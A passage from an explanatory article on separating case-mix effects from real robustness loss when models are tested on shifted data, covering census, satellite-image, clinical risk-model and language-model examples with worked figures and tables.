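In the example, the classifier would give a hard case a 75% probability of coming from the target and an easy one 33%. A hard source case therefore counts 2.25 times as much as an easy one. The source cases must be ones the model did not train on, since memorization would raise its source score and make the drop look larger.

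### Results on census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tried the method on shifts whose causes they partly knew. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost in each step.

| Model and move | Source to shared inputs | Changed relation | Shared to target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, only people up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
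| Employment, too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, training that hides the domain | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

For the move from West Virginia to Maryland, the researchers deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so leaving it out made the relation between the recorded traits and employment differ between the two states. The method attributed about three quarters of the drop to a change in this relation, with a standard error of about one point. When the researchers added education and trained a new model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

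The age experiments show why the input terms don't measure difficulty. A model trained only on people up to 25 scored 66% on the general population, about 17 points below its score on young people. Nearly all of that drop is in the last column. Some of it probably reflects a harder task, because most young people are still in school, which makes their employment easier to predict. But a model trained on people of all ages scored 73%, so at least 7 of the 17 points were a loss of robustness.

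In the milder version, the training data covered all ages but had too many young people. The model trained on it scored roughly 76% in its source domain and 69% on the general population. When the researchers reweighted the same data to match the general population, the new model scored 80% there. The whole drop was therefore avoidable, even though the decomposition attributes almost all of it to the inputs. Older people had been hard for the first model largely because they had too little weight in its training data.

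The satellite task was to classify land use, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 or later. Comparing such images pixel by pixel makes little sense, so Cai and colleagues described each one by the features from the network's second-to-last layer. They compared standard training with a method called DANN, which trains a network to compute features that don't reveal whether an image is from the source or the target.

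Both networks lost about 7 points on the same images and labels. With standard training, the whole loss was attributed to a change in the inputs. DANN mostly removed that part, but the loss was instead attributed to a change in the land use that the same features indicated. The share of a drop that the mix explains therefore depends on how the tester describes the cases, and two reasonable descriptions can give opposite answers.

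### When the domains barely overlap

If no input occurs in both domains, there is no shared population and the decomposition is invalid. Slight overlap is more likely to mislead, because the formulas still produce numbers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 source cases have a weight of 0.5 and the rest have a weight of 0.001. The weighted error rate is then about as precise as one from 14 equally weighted cases.

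Those few cases may also be unusual. In the experiment with people up to 25, the domains overlapped only in that age group, so the 0.0 for a changed relation applies only to young people. If the relation between traits and employment had changed for older people, the effect would have appeared in the last column, combined with the effects of difficulty and lack of training data.

A tester should check the domain classifier's accuracy before interpreting the three terms. If the classifier can identify the domain of nearly every case, the middle term covers only the few cases that could plausibly come from either domain. This will happen with English and Greek questions, for example, because their alphabets differ. The tester can instead describe the questions by topic, length or required reasoning steps, so that the domains overlap again. But anything left out of the description, including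 the language itself, can then appear as a changed relation.

### Risk models in medicine

Medical statisticians had worked on the same problem earlier, with simpler models. A clinical risk model adds up weighted patient characteristics and converts the sum, called the linear predictor, into the probability of an outcome such as death within six months. External validation means testing the model on patients other than those used to develop it. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* estimates that researchers had externally validated only around 14% of clinical prediction models in 2025.

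Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. The usual score for it is the c-statistic, the probability that a patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Discrimination falls in a more uniform population even if every predicted risk is correct. If half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, a model that predicts these risks exactly has a c-statistic of 0.90. If the risks at another hospital are 40% and 60%, a model that predicts them exactly has a c-statistic of only 0.60. The patients there are more alike, so chance has more influence on which of them fall ill.

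Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values to separate this effect from errors in the model's coefficients, the weights it gives to patient characteristics. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, explain how to calculate two of them:

- For the model-based c-statistic, the tester calculates each new patient's risk from the model and generates artificial outcomes with exactly those probabilities, at least 100 times per patient. The c-statistic on these outcomes is the one to expect if the model is correct for the new patients.
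- For the refitted c-statistic, the tester keeps the model's predictors but estimates new coefficients from the new patients' real outcomes.

The first benchmark divides the drop in two:

drop = (c at development − model-based c) + (model-based c − observed c)

The first bracket is the effect of case mix. The second is the shortfall that case mix doesn't explain.

A later measure, the model-based concordance, replaces the artificial outcomes with a formula. If two patients have predicted risks of 80% and 30%, the chance that only the first has the outcome is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance that only the second has it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If exactly one of them has it, the probability that the model ranked them correctly is 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or about 90%. The concordance averages this probability over all pairs, giving more weight to pairs in which exactly one patient is likely to have the outcome.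 *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* points out that the calculation uses no observed outcomes, so wrong coefficients can't affect it the way they affect the observed score.

That paper adds a calibrated version. The tester first estimates the slope relating the linear predictor to real outcomes in the new population. A slope of 1 means the coefficients are right on average, and a slope below 1 means the relation is weaker than the model assumes. The tester then uses the slope to correct the predicted risks and recalculates the concordance from them, which gives the discrimination to expect given that relation.

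Nieboer and colleagues applied the two benchmarks to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement responses and pupil reactions. The model's c-statistic was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it. They tested it in 14 other studies, four of which are in the table. A minus sign means that the case mix should have raised the c-statistic.

| Study | Observed c | Model-based c | Refitted c | Drop from case mix | Remaining shortfall |
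|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

In SLIN, the score dropped slightly, mostly because the patients were more alike. In HIT I, the score rose slightly, which would probably have satisfied a tester. But the patients varied so much more that a correct model should have reached 0.77. This resembles Calderon and colleagues' Unobserved scenario, in which an easier target domain hides a loss of robustness.

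The refitted model stands in for a target-trained system. In SAP, refitting recovers the whole shortfall of 0.05, so the old coefficients caused it. In PHARMOS, refitting recovers only 0.02 of the 0.06. The other 0.04 can't be a loss of robustness in the sense used here, since a model with the same three predictors and freshly estimated coefficients would not have done better. Those predictors were less informative about who died. A tester who stopped at the model-based c-statistic would have attributed the full 0.06 to the model. The refitted values are slightly too high because the same patients were used for fitting and testing, though with only three predictors the effect should be small.

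The observed c-statistic can also exceed the model-based value. In another of the studies, it was 0.85 while the model-based value was 0.73, so the predictors must have been more closely related to death than the model assumed.

Nieboer and colleagues also simulated populations in which they knew whether the model was correct. When the new patients varied three quarters as much as the old ones, a correct model's c-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88. When the new patients varied more but the predictor had a weaker effect, the c-statistic stayed at 0.92, although a correct model would have reached 0.96. A test based on the change in the c-statistic was significant in 18% to 39% of the samples where the model was correct, and in at most 3% of those where it was wrong.

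### How different the new patients are

A good result on new patients is weak evidence of robustness if they are almost the same as the old ones. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, therefore recommend three steps: measure how much the two groups of patients differ, measure the model's performance, and interpret that performance in light of the difference.

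For the comparison, they train a membership model to predict which sample a patient comes from. It works like the domain classifier of Cai and colleagues but also uses the outcome. They also compare the mean and spread of the linear predictor. A wider spread means the patients are more varied, which makes them easier for a correct model to rank.

Their example is a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, developed on 1,295 primary care patients with a c-statistic of 0.79.

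| New sample | c-statistic of the membership model | Spread of predicted risks | c-statistic of the clot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, primary care | 0.56 | about the same | 0.76 |
| 2, primary care | 0.71 | wider | 0.82 |
| 3, hospital care | 0.68 | wider | 0.85 |

The membership model could barely distinguish sample 1 from the original patients, so testing the clot model on sample 1 mostly showed that the result could be reproduced. Samples 2 and 3 were real tests of transfer. The clot model discriminated better on them, as expected from their wider spread, so the higher scores don't mean that it suited those patients better than the original ones.

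In the hospital sample the model also predicted risks that were systematically too low. This doesn't show up in the c-statistic, which depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Debray and colleagues suggest that such differences may arise because the model lacks important predictors. In that case, comparing the patients' recorded characteristics is not enough, and interpreting the result takes clinical expertise.

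Gulati, Brazil and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, applied the model-based benchmark on a larger scale. They matched 63 published models with patients from up to four large trials. The median c-statistic fell from 0.77 to 0.63 among models whose original value was available. About half of the lost discrimination came from a narrower case mix and half from the models being wrong for the new patients.

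Models lost a median of 42% of their discrimination above chance on new patients whom clinical experts judged closely related to the original ones, and about two thirds of that loss came from case mix. For distantly related patients, the median loss was 67%, about half of it from case mix. Errors in the models thus accounted for roughly 14 percentage points of the loss among closely related patients and 33 among distantly related ones. One would expect this pattern if the benchmark separates the two causes. These figures come from a preprint, and the loss attributed to models being "wrong for the new patients" may include the effect of predictors that had become less informative, as in PHARMOS.

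### Applications to language systems

Recent applications to language models are harder to find and less complete than the medical ones. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces SHIFT, a method that looks for subgroups in which a model's performance has dropped. One example uses DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to detect toxic comments on online articles, with data from a public benchmark rather than a deployed system.

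The source domain was comments that don't mention women, and the target was comments that do. Accuracy was only 1.3% lower in the target. SHIFT still found evidence that a change in the inputs lowered accuracy by more than 5% in a subgroup of at least 5% of comments. It found no evidence that the relation between comments and labels had changed, but this doesn't rule out a small change. Comparing the subgroup's comments in the two domains suggested a difference in topics as a possible cause.

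The subgroup is more useful to a moderator than the average because it shows which comments to collect or reweight. But it doesn't show whether its topics are hard for any system or only for this one. The classifier represents each comment as 768 numbers with no obvious meaning, so the researchers recommend either translating the numbers into readable concepts or having people compare the comments.

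General-purpose chatbots could be studied in a similar way if testers had prompts from before and after a shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses prompts that people sent to a deployed language model. Its framework, LENS, trains models on some of these prompts, paired with answers from a stronger "teacher" model. It then tests the models on prompts from settings that differ in ways that could arise after deployment, and measures the size of the shift and the models' performance.

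Separating the part of such a drop that comes from the mix of cases from the rest would also require a score for every answer and enough similar prompts in both settings. Scoring is a likely source of error. If a grader is stricter about medical answers than about travel advice, a shift towards medical prompts will look like a shift towards harder prompts.

### What the remainder can contain

The part of a drop that the mix doesn't explain isn't necessarily a loss of robustness. In the opening example, the model's success rate on hard cases fell from 60% to 54%. Suppose there were two kinds of hard cases, one that the model gets right 70% of the time and another that it gets right 50% of the time. If the two kinds were equally common in the source, but the harder kind made up 80% of hard cases in the target, the change in mix alone would lower the success rate to 54%. That would account for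 3.6 of the 4 points that looked like worse performance.

This happened in the Maryland result, where a difference in education that the data didn't record looked like a changed relation. Measuring a feature badly has the same effect in a milder form, as the noisy matching of ImageNet-v2 showed. Testers can reduce the remainder by recording more features, but each one makes the domains easier to tell apart and so shrinks the overlap that the comparison depends on.

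A changed relation may also mean noisier labels. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases in both domains, but annotators in the target domain record the wrong answer at random 10% of the time. The model's measured score there will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The decomposition would attribute the 6-point drop to a changed relation, though the model is as good as before and the cases are no harder. Retraining on those labels wouldn't bring the score back to 80%. Before paying for new training data, the tester should have experts relabel a sample of the model's apparent failures and apparent successes in the target domain.
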